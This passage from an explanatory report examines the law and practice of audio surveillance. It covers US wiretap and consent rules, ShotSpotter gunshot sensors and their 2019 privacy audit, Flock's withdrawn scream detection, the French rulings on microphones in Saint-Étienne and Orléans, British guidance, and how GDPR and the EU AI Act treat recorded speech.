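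The fiscal note gives one reason the bill might have been unattractive. Replacing the equipment would have cost about $10,000 per bus, or $7.5 million in all, because the existing systems didn't let drivers switch the sound on and off. Two counties had bought cameras with built-in microphones that recorded all the time. Most of Baltimore's metro cars, however, had cameras that could record sound but lacked the necessary circuitry, which the agency said it could add within about six months at fairly low cost. Once an agency has bought equipment that can record everything, limiting the recording may cost more than letting it continue.

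### States that require everyone's consent

State laws can be stricter than the federal Act. By the fiscal note's count in 2016, Maryland was one of 12 states that required the consent of every participant, known as all-party consent. Most of those laws expressly covered only conversations in which people could reasonably expect privacy.

California's law protects any "confidential communication", meaning a conversation whose circumstances reasonably indicate that a participant wants it kept among the people taking part. The definition excludes public gatherings and any situation where the participants should expect someone to overhear or record them. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that the subject of the conversation doesn't matter. Two people discussing the weather on an empty beach are protected if they reasonably believe that nobody is listening or recording.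 If one of them secretly records the conversation, that person breaks the law in California but not in New York, which requires only one participant's consent.

All-party consent laws mainly restrict participants in a conversation. They add less protection against strangers, because a stranger who secretly records a private conversation usually has no participant's consent and so already breaks the federal rule. The definition of protected speech matters more for strangers, and it varies by state. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that in *Commonwealth v. Denison* a Massachusetts court excluded voices recorded by a gunshot detector, while in *People v. Johnson* a California court admitted such a recording.

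### One conversation at a bus stop

Suppose the two friends from the café are now waiting at a bus stop. One quietly repeats, "I'm seeing a lawyer on Thursday, but don't tell Daniel." Four devices record the sentence: a city microphone in the shelter, the other friend's phone, the glasses of a stranger walking past, and a camera with a microphone above a shop door. The table shows how each recording would likely be treated under federal law, and under California law where it differs.

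| Recorder | Nobody nearby could hear | A passer-by could hear |
|---|---|---|
| City microphone | Probably unlawful without a warrant | Probably lawful |
| Participant's phone | Lawful federally, unlawful in California | Lawful |
| Stranger's glasses | Unlawful if deliberate, uncertain if accidental | Probably lawful |
| Shop's microphone | Probably unlawful, uncertain if accidental | Probably lawful |

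Under the courthouse rulings, the city's position depends on how the friends talk. They resemble the San Mateo suspects if they keep their voices down and check who is nearby, and the men at the Oakland bus stop if they talk over the traffic. A microphone that runs all day will record both kinds of conversation, and its operator can't know in advance which it will pick up. A sign on the shelter would help the city argue that the friends had no reasonable expectation of privacy, or had consented to being recorded, although people who need a bus can't easily go elsewhere.

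The friend's phone is the easiest case. Because she is part of the conversation, federal law lets her record it and give the recording to the police, Daniel or an AI company, unless she made it in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong. In California, she would need the other speakers' consent if the conversation was confidential.

The stranger is not part of the conversation, so he cannot rely on his own consent to the recording. His best defence is that he could hear the words as he walked by. If his glasses picked up a whisper that he couldn't hear, that defence fails. He could still argue that he recorded the sentence by accident while filming his walk, since the Act punishes only intentional interception. The friends could answer that he deliberately recorded everything within range. The same dispute arises when a note-taking app records people at the next table, and lawsuits over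 such apps may help to settle it.

The shop could also argue that the recording was accidental, but that argument weakens once the owner knows the camera picks up talk at the bus stop and still leaves it running. The Act also has a clause on intercepting talk at business premises, so being on private property is no excuse. But if one of the friends walks in and talks to the cashier, the cashier is a participant and can consent to the recording under federal law.

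### Whether a transcript that nobody reads is an interception

The microphone in the shelter might turn speech into text, delete the sound at once, and store the text in a file that nobody opens. The Act's wording gives good grounds for calling this an interception. Congress added the words "or other" to "aural" in 1986, so acquiring a conversation no longer has to involve hearing it, and a transcript contains its substance. In *United States v. Turk* (1976), a federal appeals court reasoned that a hidden recorder acquires a conversation when it records it, even if nobody is listening. The San Mateo agents didn't listen live either, and that didn't make their recordings lawful, although they did play them later. If unread transcripts didn't count as interceptions, an operator could transcribe everyone and decide later whose conversations to read.

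On the other side, "acquisition" suggests that somebody gains something, and it is hard to say what a person has lost if no human learns what they said. The findings Congress published with the 1968 Act describe devices that people use "to overhear" private talk, which implies a listener. Counting all automatic processing as acquisition could also create legal problems for harmless tools. For example, a gunshot detector may need to analyse a few seconds of street sound, including voices, to determine that it contains no gunshot.

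The argument that software is intercepting conversations is stronger when it keeps a transcript, which someone can read at any time, than when it checks the sound for one thing and discards the rest. A program that keeps only certain phrases falls between the two, but it seems closer to a wiretap than to a gunshot detector because it has to process the meaning of everyone's words to find those phrases.

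*Turk* is less helpful to people whose voices are already in an archive. The police in that case had played a cassette they found in a car, and the court held that playing it was not a new interception. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1046. Definition—"Intercept"* cites the case to support a narrow reading, in which a person intercepts a conversation only by taking part in acquiring it as it happens. On this reading, running new transcription software over an old and lawful recording is not an interception. This leaves a large gap, because newer software can get so much out of old audio.

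### Whether lawful snippets can add up to a search

A passer-by could overhear any one of the remarks the friends make loudly at the bus stop each morning, but could not collect a month of them along with everything the friends say at the station, in the park and on the bus. The question is whether a government that collects all of this has carried out a search, even though each recording would be lawful on its own.

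The Supreme Court has come closest to this in cases about location. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a person's phone location records, even though strangers could have seen many of the movements. In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* extended the rule to a few hours of data, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones near a given place at a given time. Google gave them the location history that led to Okello Chatrie. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a 6–3 majority that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

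These cases support treating the collection of many snippets as a search. *Carpenter* shows that a person can have a right to privacy in a record of their movements even if each movement was visible to somebody, and conversation usually reveals more than movement does. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to cameras in 2021, when it ruled against Baltimore's use of planes to photograph most of the city in daylight. Like a network of street microphones, that programme used the government's own sensors and covered people nobody suspected of a crime.

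The case against is that people choose to speak aloud, often in front of listeners they can see, while a phone generates location records without its owner doing anything. Much of the argument in *Chatrie* was about whether people lose their rights by sharing data with a company, which is irrelevant when the city owns the microphone. It is also unclear how many remarks would be too many. *Chatrie* may even make the accumulation argument less useful. If two hours of location data are enough, the Court may care more about the type of data than the amount, and lower courts could decide that loud public talk isn't a sensitive type.

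The argument that a search has occurred seems strongest when software links the snippets to a person. Unconnected remarks from a bus stop reveal little about any one speaker, but software could use a voiceprint to compile one person's remarks into a record of their daily life. Courts could then treat the linking, or a query for one person's words, as the search, without treating the original recording as one.

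A search can be lawful with a valid warrant, and in *Chatrie* the Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid. If those courts accept warrants that name a place and time instead of a suspect, police may ask for every word a city's microphones recorded near a robbery. The Wiretap Act's stricter warrant requirement wouldn't apply to speech that passers-by could hear, because the Act doesn't count such speech as an oral communication.

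## Gunshot detectors and other sound sensors

Police in many American cities already use microphones above the streets to locate gunfire. The largest system by far is ShotSpotter, from the California company SoundThinking. It is a form of sound event detection, so the software detects bangs rather than words. But the microphones pick up any sound that is loud enough, including voices, and prosecutors have tried to use recorded voices as evidence in at least two murder cases.

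### From a bang to a police alert

The Policing Project at New York University's law school published the fullest public account of the system in 2019, *Privacy Audit & Assessment of ShotSpotter, Inc.'s Gunshot Detection Technology*. The company fixes its sensors to buildings and lampposts, typically 20 to 30 feet (six to nine metres) up. Each contains a microphone about as good as a smartphone's. The height extends a sensor's range and reduces street noise, so the company needs fewer sensors. Its chief executive, Ralph Clark, told the national ACLU around 2015 that it used 15 to 20 per square mile.

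The software analyses sound continuously and looks for "impulsive" noises, which are loud and start and stop suddenly. Gunshots fit that description, but so do fireworks and some construction work. To locate the source, the system compares the times at which the noise reached different sensors:

distance to B - distance to A = speed of sound × (arrival time at B - arrival time at A)

If a shot reaches sensor A half a second before sensor B, the gun was about 170 metres closer to A, because sound travels roughly 340 metres a second. All the points 170 metres closer to A than to B form a curve on the map. A third sensor gives another curve, and the two usually cross where the shot came from. At least three sensors must therefore detect a sound before the system can report its location.

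It then alerts a review centre, unless the software has classified the noise as something else, such as a helicopter. A reviewer listens to short clips from the nearby sensors, looks at pictures of the sound waves and decides whether someone fired a gun. If so, police receive the location, the number of shots and one clip, usually within a minute, according to the company. The company keeps the clips indefinitely.

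Each sensor also stores everything it picks up in a rolling buffer. If police believe the system missed a shot, they can ask the company to look for it, but they need evidence such as bullet casings or an eyewitness. Staff look for a bang in a picture of the stored sound, then download that portion and listen to it. In 2019 the company handled three or four of these requests a day. The buffer is the main privacy concern because it can contain speech from hours when nobody fired a gun.

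Conversation can't realistically trigger an alert. If 20 sensors are spread evenly over a square mile, neighbouring sensors are about 360 metres apart. Under the open-air formula given earlier, speech that measures 60 decibels at one metre would fall to about 9 decibels over that distance. A shout 20 decibels louder would still be well below the noise of a quiet night when it arrived.

The buffer is different, because a person standing directly under a sensor may be only a few metres from it. But even if each sensor could pick up usable speech within 20 metres, which is optimistic for a busy street, 20 sensors per square mile would cover only about 1 percent of the area. Recording most outdoor conversation would require roughly a hundred times as many.

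### The 2019 audit

Toronto's police decided against ShotSpotter in early 2019, after residents raised concerns, including about privacy. The company then approached the Policing Project, which agreed to examine ShotSpotter on condition that it had full access and control over what it published. The auditors read contracts and training materials, interviewed staff and watched the review centre at work. The company withheld only the names of some third parties that received its data, because of its contracts with them.

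The company also paid for the auditors' time and travel. It had given their organisation unrestricted funding since 2018, and Clark sat on its advisory board. The auditors disclosed all of this, but it is a good reason to give less weight to their overall judgement that the risk of voice surveillance was "extremely low in practice". Their specific findings about how the system worked are more useful. The method they describe includes no test of how much speech a sensor picks up, and they did not assess how accurately the system detects gunfire.

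They made 11 recommendations, and the company accepted nearly all of them outright. The most important was to cut the audio stored on each sensor from 72 hours to 30, since police reported most missed shots within 30 hours. In New York the period has since fallen to 24 hours, according to the NYPD's *ShotSpotter Impact & Use Policy* (2026), but an undated page of privacy answers from SoundThinking gives 30 hours.

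Earlier public figures for how long sensors kept audio varied more. *Gunfire Game Changer or Big Brother's Hidden Ears?* (Gecas, 2016), a law review article, cites Clark as saying that sensors recorded over old audio within five hours. The ACLU interviewer had the impression that it was 48 hours. The setting may have changed over the years, but people living near the sensors had no way to check it.

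The auditors also got the company to limit every clip to one second before and one second after the gunfire. Clips from missed shots had previously included up to two seconds before and four after. At a normal speaking rate, the change reduces the speech a clip can capture around the shots from about 15 words to five. A long gun battle still produces a longer clip, which includes anything people shout between the shots.

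The company also promised to refuse requests for additional audio and to fight subpoenas in court. Clark had told the ACLU that the company had never received a subpoena for stored recordings. The auditors admitted that a company's policy might not prevent disclosure if a judge ordered it.

The company resisted only one of the auditors' recommendations, which was to avoid putting sensors in places such as public housing, clinics and houses of worship where possible. It would promise only reasonable efforts to do so, because many of its customers have gun violence close to public housing and gaps in coverage would make the system less useful.

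### Which protections the company could reverse

Most of the protections depend on software or company policy.

| Protection | What it depends on | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors are high up and far apart | Physical layout | Many more sensors, or lower ones |
| Three sensors must detect a sound | Software, and the distance between sensors | A software update |
| Sensors overwrite audio after 24 or 30 hours | Software setting | An update, within the limits of the memory |
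| Clips include one second on either side | Software setting | An update |
| Police can't reach stored audio | The company's business model | A new type of contract |
| The company refuses requests for more audio | Company policy | A change of policy or a court order |
| The company withholds exact sensor locations | Company policy | A change of policy or a court order |

Before 2012, police agencies controlled the review and downloading of audio. The company then moved this work to its own review centre and began selling alerts as a service. This improved privacy, but it was a technical and business decision, and no law prevents the company from reversing it.

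Software can change much faster. The auditors sent their recommendations in May 2019, and the company expected to have the 30-hour limit on all its sensors by early August. It could presumably raise the limit just as quickly. Clark offered to allow inspection of the source code under a confidentiality agreement, but the ACLU thought this would not be enough because an upgrade could replace the code at any time.

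The NYPD says that the devices "cannot be used to covertly listen to conversations", but the audit supports only the claim that such use is unlikely. The auditors found that staff could not listen live. However, one of the safeguards in the audit requires a supervisor's approval before an employee downloads more than one minute of audio for an incident, so employees evidently can download more than a minute.

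A limit on stored audio also wouldn't stop a sensor from keeping transcripts. Nobody has shown that ShotSpotter makes transcripts, and its sensors are badly placed for transcribing speech.

### Voices in two murder cases

The two best-known recordings date from before the 2012 change. In 2007 a sensor in East Oakland recorded Tyrone Lyles as he lay dying from a gunshot wound. Splinter's *Is NYC's new gunshot detection system recording private conversations?* quotes him asking someone he called "Ar", "why you do me like that, dude?" Prosecutors used the recording to help convict Arliton Johnson of murder, and the California court allowed its use in *People v. Johnson*.

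That result is unsurprising, given California's exception for talk that others are likely to overhear. The company says that all the voices its sensors had caught were people yelling in public within seconds of gunfire. The recorded voice was also the victim's, so Johnson could hardly argue that the sensors had captured his own private words.

The other recording comes from New Bedford, Massachusetts, where Jason Denison and Jonathan Flores exchanged gunfire in December 2011. A stray bullet killed Michael Pina, who was 20. Denison at first denied being involved, but according to Gecas, a sensor had recorded someone shouting "No, Jason! No, Jason!" Prosecutors charged both men with murder and wanted to use the recording.

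In *Commonwealth v. Denison* (2015), a Massachusetts trial judge suppressed a recording of an argument captured by gunshot sensors. The judge agreed with prosecutors that Denison had no reasonable expectation of privacy, because anyone passing could hear the argument and a crowd of neighbours did. But the state's wiretap law still protected the words, because Denison didn't know anyone was recording them. The judge also found that the interception was wilful, because police had "purposefully directed the placement of the sensors". In the judge's view, the legislature had meant to prohibit this kind of "continuous secret audio surveillance of selective urban neighborhoods".

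The two courts could therefore agree on how loud the voices were and still reach opposite results, because the Massachusetts court gave more weight to the secrecy of the recording. Its finding on wilfulness may be harder to repeat today, because the company's engineers now choose the exact locations and do not disclose them to police. This policy, which the auditors recommended to protect privacy, could make the recordings easier to use in court, although police still decide which neighbourhoods the system covers.

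Gecas argues that federal wiretap law would also keep recorded conversation out of a trial. That seems too broad, since few people shouting in a street would meet the federal Act's test for protected speech. Her simpler alternative is for courts to admit the gunshots and exclude the voices. This would remove much of the incentive to use gunshot sensors for eavesdropping, but it would also exclude evidence like Lyles's last words.

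Police may find it harder to justify recording quiet speech than shouting. The NYPD says it doesn't need a court's permission to use ShotSpotter because the sensors process sound from public places where people have no reasonable expectation of privacy. The ruling on the San Mateo courthouse microphones contradicts the idea that people never have such an expectation in public. Two people whispering under a sensor at 3 a.m. might well have one, even if nobody retrieves the recording.

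It's also hard to know how often the sensors record speech. The company has acknowledged three cases of recorded shouting in three million incidents over a decade. But these appear to be the cases that attracted attention, and many more clips could contain a few audible words.

### Flock and the detection of screams

Flock Safety is best known for cameras that read licence plates, but it also sells a gunshot detector, formerly called Raven. In October 2025, Guariglia (2025) warned on behalf of EFF, in *Flock's Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices*, that Flock was adding detection of "human distress". Flock first advertised that the feature would listen for "screaming", then changed the word to "distress". French cities had already experimented with similar street sensors.

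Flock dropped the feature in July 2026 (Guariglia, 2026, *Victory! Flock Ends Rollout of Audio "Distress Detection" of Human Voices*). Guariglia credits public pressure, but quotes Flock as saying it acted after "careful consideration and community consultation". Both explanations could be true, and Flock had responded to EFF by name about its criticism before dropping the feature.

EFF's main objections were that recording voices in this way would break eavesdropping laws in several states, that the system could send armed police to every loud argument, and that microphones cities had bought to detect gunfire might start listening for people without anyone having asked the public.

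The legal objection depends on what the software does. A scream has no words, so a program that only labels it and immediately discards the sound may not acquire the contents of anything. But if the device also records what people say before and after the scream, the legal position is much closer to *Denison*.

Even a fairly accurate scream detector could prompt unnecessary police visits, because harmless screams are so much more common than emergencies that most of its alerts would be false. As an invented example, suppose a neighbourhood has two real cries for help in a week and 500 harmless shrieks from children, football fans and people leaving bars. A detector that catches 90 percent of the real cries and wrongly reports 5 percent of the harmless shrieks would produce about 27 alerts, of which 25 would be false.

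The third objection is the most relevant to mass conversation capture. Flock planned to deliver distress detection through its gunshot detectors, which is good evidence that a company can give street microphones a new purpose after cities have accepted them. The microphones stayed in place when Flock withdrew the feature, and its marketing still offers to detect "community disruption", which includes fireworks and street stunts in cars. No court or legislature forbade distress detection, so Flock could bring it back.

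### Sensors in schools

Schools are a more favourable setting for recording speech. EFF's *Gunshot Detection* describes gunfire detectors that companies sell specifically for schools, and one vendor, EAGL, that also makes vape detectors and panic buttons for schools. Other school sensors detect aggressive voices or particular words.

An aggression detector can work from volume and tone, but a keyword detector has to process words, as a smart speaker does to detect its wake word. If it does this inside the device and keeps nothing else, it captures very little, but the school has to trust the vendor about that, as cities do with ShotSpotter.

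Distance offers much less protection indoors. A student might stand two metres from a ceiling sensor, while a pedestrian might be eight metres from one on a street pole. By the open-air formula, the student's voice would be 12 decibels louder at the microphone, and there is usually no traffic noise. Echo would make transcription harder, but a microphone in a quiet corridor could pick up ordinary talk that a street sensor would miss. Students also have to be there, and the same people pass the same sensors every day, which would make it easier to link each person's remarks.

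### Whether gunshot detection works

Police value the alerts largely because people often don't call to report gunfire. Route Fifty's *Gunfire Detection Technology Spreads, Raises Privacy Concerns* (2020) cites a 2016 study that found shots often go unreported when they hit nobody. A senior officer in Cincinnati said police responded to 15 percent of gun incidents before they had ShotSpotter and 100 percent afterwards. The 100 percent figure can't be quite right, since police can't count shots that both residents and sensors missed, but the improvement may still be large. Cincinnati planned to pay $900,000 a year to cover 13 square miles, or about $69,000 per square mile.

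The results look much worse when measured by what police find after they arrive. Chicago's inspector general found that fewer than 10 percent of alerts led to evidence of a gun crime, according to EFF. A 2013 investigation by the radio station WNYC classed 75 percent of alerts in Newark, New Jersey, as false alarms, Splinter reports. *ShotSpotter and the Misfires of Gunshot Detection Technology*, by the advocacy group S.T.O.P., concludes that more than 90 percent of police deployments in response to alerts appear useless.

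None of these figures is an error rate for the software, because somebody can fire into the air and leave before the police arrive, and officers may not find a casing in the dark. But if most alerts lead to nothing anyone can confirm, police also can't show that the system is accurate. The company has advertised falls in gunfire of 60 to 90 percent where it has sensors, while S.T.O.P. says gun crime stays largely unchanged. An advertised fall is weak evidence that the sensors reduce gunfire unless it is compared with the change in similar neighbourhoods that had no sensors.

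ShotSpotter (2021) also cites its record in court, listing 16 times its evidence survived admissibility challenges and support from two state supreme courts. But in *People v. Hardy* (Justia), a California appeals court overturned one of a man's convictions because the trial judge had admitted a ShotSpotter recording without first holding a hearing on it. The recording was the only clear evidence that the gun was semi-automatic.

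Human review adds another uncertainty. According to KTVZ's *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*, employees often change the software's classification of a sound, and court records show that they sometimes alter the location or number of shots at the request of police. These changes can make an alert more accurate, but they also let police influence evidence that a jury may assume a machine produced.

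False alarms can do serious harm even if the sensors record no speech. Techdirt recounts that Chicago police responding to an alert fired at a child who was lighting fireworks. Chicago's inspector general found that officers had stopped and frisked people partly because of the number of alerts in an area. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* describes a similar worry about over-policing in minority neighbourhoods. These are stronger objections to ShotSpotter as it operates now than eavesdropping is.

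### How widely police use the systems

ShotSpotter operated in nearly 100 jurisdictions in 2019, according to the Policing Project, and the company later claimed more than 150 customers. New York switched on 300 microphones in Brooklyn and the Bronx in 2015 and was still using the system in February 2026. Other cities have turned it down or, like Dayton, Ohio, cancelled their contracts.

The number of customers is a poor measure of the area the sensors cover, which Gecas put at about 275 square miles in the United States in the mid-2010s. At Clark's figure of 15 to 20 sensors per square mile, that would have meant roughly 4,000 to 5,500 microphones. The network has probably grown since then, but people still carry far more phones through the same streets. When the ACLU asked about having a sensor outside one's home, Clark also compared the sensors to phones, pointing out that a phone "has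 a better microphone".

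## City microphones in France and Britain

American cities can buy gunshot sensors mostly because no law clearly forbids them, but a French city needs a legal basis to handle any personal data. That requirement decided the two best-known French cases, in Saint-Étienne and Orléans, even though the microphones in Orléans never stored any sound. British law is looser and depends more on whether a council can justify each system.

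### The warning to Saint-Étienne

In 2019 Saint-Étienne planned to put microphones across its Tarentaize-Beaubrun-Couriot district. According to the magazine Echo Bruit, software from a start-up called Serenicity would detect the sounds of accidents, vandalism and antisocial behaviour. Staff would then check each alert through the city's surveillance cameras before sending anyone. If the trial went well, the city might extend it to every district. The magazine said the sensors would detect only the "sound signature" of an event, not the conversations of passers-by.

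On 25 October 2019 the president of France's data protection authority, the CNIL, warned the city that the scheme might break data protection law and could not go ahead in any case without a suitable legal basis. A member of parliament from the governing party then asked the interior ministry to provide one. Fugit, in *Expérimentation de la signature du son*, argued that sound detection was less intrusive than facial recognition and would be useful at the 2023 Rugby World Cup and the 2024 Olympics.

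The ministry's reply in September 2020 mostly supported the CNIL. Microphones that pick up everything may collect what French law calls sensitive data, such as political opinions, religious beliefs and health details, which nobody may process without a specific exemption. The ministry also pointed to the criminal code, which punishes anyone who deliberately invades another person's privacy by capturing private or confidential words without the speaker's consent. It concluded that only parliament could set the rules for such a system, and said it hadn't decided whether to propose any.

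### The Orléans experiment

Orléans tried a similar system two years later. On 12 October 2021 its mayor signed a contract with the company Sensivic to test the detection of "abnormal noises", and the sensors went up in November. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, sued in December and complained to the CNIL two days later. The complaint, *Plainte concernant l’expérimentation à Orléans d’un dispositif de détection automatisée de sons* (Le Querrec, 2021), said the system closely resembled the one the CNIL had already warned Saint-Étienne about.

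The sensors cut sound into samples of about ten milliseconds and compared them with stored examples of breaking glass, bangs and cries. If a sample matched, the nearest surveillance camera turned towards the source and an operator received an alert. CNIL inspectors found that the sensors neither recorded nor transmitted sound, and that no data lasted longer than 64 milliseconds. That is about a sixth of a word at a normal speaking rate, and less than a millionth of the time that ShotSpotter's sensors keep audio.

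The city therefore had a better privacy argument than most American customers of gunshot detectors, but it badly overstated its case. It told the court that the devices didn't capture sound and only detected vibrations, but every microphone works by detecting vibrations. The devices covered frequencies from 50 to 16,000 hertz, easily enough for clear speech, and only the software prevented them from keeping conversations.

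The CNIL reached its decision in September 2023. It told La Quadrature du Net in a letter (CNIL, 2023) that the system had been unlawful while linked to the cameras, because the French internal security code lets towns install video surveillance only without sound. It held the city and Sensivic jointly responsible and formally reminded both of their legal obligations, but did not announce a fine. The city had already disconnected the sensors from its cameras on 27 October 2022, but Sensivic kept them running to improve its product.

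### Why the court annulled the contract

In its ruling of 12 July 2024, the Tribunal administratif d'Orléans (2024) first held that the combined system of microphones and cameras processed personal data, which European law defines as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A ten-millisecond sample of breaking glass does not identify anyone by itself, but the alert turned a camera towards the noise, and the operator could then identify whoever had made it or was standing nearby.

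The city argued that the contract didn't require it to link the sensors to cameras. The court found that the contract provided for the link, and that the city council's decision and public statements by the deputy mayor for security showed that the link was the trial's whole purpose. The city had also weakened its argument in 2022 by telling the same court that the device's purpose was to work with another security system, as quoted in Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2024), *Deuxièmes observations complémentaires*, a brief for La Quadrature du Net.

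Once personal data was involved, the city needed one of six legal grounds:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- protecting someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority
- legitimate interests, which public authorities can't use for their official tasks

Orléans could not realistically get consent from everyone on a pavement, and no law obliged it to install microphones. The most plausible legal ground was the mayor's policing powers, but the law requires the processing to be necessary for such a task. The court held that the city could not regard the system as necessary for those powers, even if it was useful.

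The distinction matters because almost any surveillance is useful to somebody. A recording of every conversation in Orléans would occasionally help to solve a crime. Necessity is a stricter test. An authority must normally show that it couldn't achieve its aim about as well in a less intrusive way. A city would need something more specific than the deputy mayor's statement that the system would "save lives", such as evidence that people often failed to report serious accidents and that the microphones detected them in time.

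However, the court gave only one sentence of reasoning on this point and didn't say what evidence would have been enough. A city with better data could try again, but it would still face the CNIL's objection that the internal security code doesn't allow sound, which evidence of usefulness would not resolve.

Orléans also relied on the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which says that nobody can prevent what the law does not forbid. The court rejected this argument because data protection law did forbid the system. If the city had won on this point, French street microphones would have been lawful until a legislature banned them, which is roughly the position of American ones.

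The ruling had little practical effect in Orléans. The court annulled the contract and ordered the city to pay La Quadrature du Net €1,500 in costs. It refused to order the city to stop using the system or delete its data, since the city had already disconnected the sensors and had never stored anything. The linked system had run for almost a year, and neither the CNIL nor the court ruled until after it ended. La Quadrature du Net complains in *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance* that Sensivic got its contract without difficulty two years after the CNIL had objected to a similar system.

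The more important result may be that the association could sue. In the Oakland courthouse case, Judge Hamilton rejected a challenge by a defendant whose voice was not on the recordings. The Orléans court let the association challenge the contract because the association's statutes commit it to opposing general surveillance, so nobody had to show that a microphone had picked up their voice. This matters because people usually don't know what the microphones have recorded. But this was a court of first instance, and other courts needn't follow its decision.

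### Sensors without cameras

The CNIL and La Quadrature du Net disagree about the sensors that Sensivic kept running after October 2022. The CNIL concluded that the sensors alone, as Sensivic had configured them, did not process personal data. It had told Orléans that the microphones were likely to pick up voices and conversations, but it considered people identifiable because the microphones were linked to cameras. Orléans argued that the system processed no personal data even with the cameras.

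La Quadrature du Net thinks the cameras make no difference. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh argues that a voice is personal data when it reaches the microphone, so anonymising it afterwards is itself processing personal data. In 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, reasoned similarly about Paris police drones that blurred the people they filmed. It ruled that the blurring didn't exempt the police, because the drones had already collected identifiable images.

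The group also argues that an alert is useless unless somebody investigates it, by camera or by sending an officer, so the system's purpose is always to identify people. Its conclusion that the technology is "illegal by its very nature" seems too broad. A log of gunshots doesn't relate to any particular person, and a city could use a month of entries to decide where to put street lights.

The argument from the drones is stronger, but its drawback is that it also covers harmless devices such as traffic noise meters. These measure only loudness, but they need microphones, which pick up voices too. On the strict reading, a city would need a legal basis for every such meter, although it would probably find one easily. The CNIL's reading exempts these meters, but makes whether the law applies depend on a setting that Sensivic could change. The CNIL did say that its conclusion covered only the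 configuration it had inspected, and that the sensors might still break other laws. It also repeated its view that only a specific law could adequately regulate this kind of system.

The court didn't settle the question, because the contract before it provided for the link to cameras.

### The 2026 guidance

The CNIL issued further guidance on 20 March 2026. According to Kurrant's *France Draws a Hard Line on Audio Capture in Video-Monitored Public Spaces*, a trade publication article, the guidance says that surveillance cameras may not capture sound in places open to the public, whether through built-in microphones or separate ones linked to them automatically. It also rules out all audio capture on public streets.

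The guidance does allow some recording indoors, for example at a reception desk or a shop counter. The recorder must be independent of any cameras, and only an employee who faces a threat may switch it on. It may cover only the area around that person's workstation, and the employer must delete the recording immediately unless there was a real incident. The organisation must also show that nothing less intrusive would work. This is close to what the failed Maryland bill would have required on buses.

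Kurrant also concludes that American-style gunshot networks would need new legislation in France, which is probably right, since they record and transmit sound. The article is less clear about sensors like Sensivic's. It describes a complete ban on street audio but also advises cities to keep their audio and video systems separate, which would be pointless if no street audio were lawful. It suggests that meters that read only decibels may fall outside the rules. A sensor that analyses sound for a few milliseconds and then deletes it is somewhere between such a meter and a recorder.

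### Britain

Westminster, in central London, has cameras that react to screams. In France, the main legal problem would be linking the microphones to the cameras, because public cameras there must not capture sound. Britain has no such rule, so a council mainly has to show that its system is necessary and proportionate under data protection law and the right to private life.

Official guidance is much stricter about recording what people say. The Home Office's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, first issued in 2013, sets a "strong presumption" against using cameras to record conversations, and councils in England and Wales must take the code into account. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has long told camera operators that such recording is highly intrusive and unlikely to be justified. However, a presumption is weaker than a ban, and this one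 doesn't clearly apply to a camera that detects a scream and keeps no sound. Such a camera would be easier to defend than one that saved the half-minute before the scream, which might contain a private argument.

The regulator has enforced this position at least once. Southampton's council required the taxis it licensed to carry cameras that recorded sound and pictures continuously. In 2012 the regulator ordered the council to stop recording sound. The council appealed, and in 2013 a tribunal upheld the order. The tribunal accepted that the council had legitimate aims, including public safety, but found that recording every conversation in every taxi was a disproportionate intrusion into private life.

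Like the court in Orléans, the tribunal accepted that the system could do some good but still found it unlawful. But the tribunal weighed the benefits of one policy against its intrusion, so other kinds of recording could still be lawful. A taxi that records sound only after someone presses a panic button would be much easier to justify. This approach gives councils more freedom but leaves residents less certain about what is lawful until somebody brings a case.

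### Data protection law and recorded speech

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as cities, and Britain kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. Police work comes under separate but related rules. Speech can be personal data in several ways at once. The CNIL pointed out to Orléans that analysing a voice can reveal what someone said, who they are and what group they might belong to. The words can also identify people who aren't there, like Daniel in the café conversation.

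An organisation that records speech must have a legal ground, tell people about it, and collect no more than its purpose requires. EDPB's *Hidden cameras*, a notice from the body that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, describes how La Samaritaine, a Paris department store, hid cameras in its stockrooms with microphones that recorded employees' personal conversations. The CNIL fined the store €100,000, partly because it considered the sound recording excessive.

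The law exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes, so it is much harder to apply to a stranger's device than to a city's. The CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026) warns about the privacy risks of wearable microphones and cameras.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of a voice much more closely than others. It treats a voice as biometric data when software uses the voice's physical or behavioural characteristics, for example to recognise the speaker. The table shows how the Act would probably apply to the main ways software can use recorded sound.

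| What the software does | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Labels a gunshot or breaking glass | Outside the biometric rules |
| Detects a raised voice | Outside them, unless it infers an emotion |
| Infers anger or fear from the sound of a voice | Banned at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
| Recognises speakers live in public places for the police | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
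| Recognises speakers in stored public recordings | High-risk |
| Turns speech into text | Outside the biometric rules |
| Infers anger or fear from a transcript | Outside the emotion rules |

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The police exceptions cover cases such as searching for a kidnapping victim or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. "High-risk" systems remain legal, but their makers and users must meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

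Those requirements may no longer be due to start on 2 August 2026, the date the Act originally set and Kurrant gives. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the biometric systems in the table. An April newsletter from the law firm DWF (2026) lists an opinion by the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, on the proposed changes.

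The Act largely does not cover plain transcription, even though it is what makes mass conversation capture useful. Some police uses of a transcript, such as profiling suspects, could still count as high-risk. But a city that transcribed street conversations without recognising anyone's voice would mostly be subject to data protection law instead.

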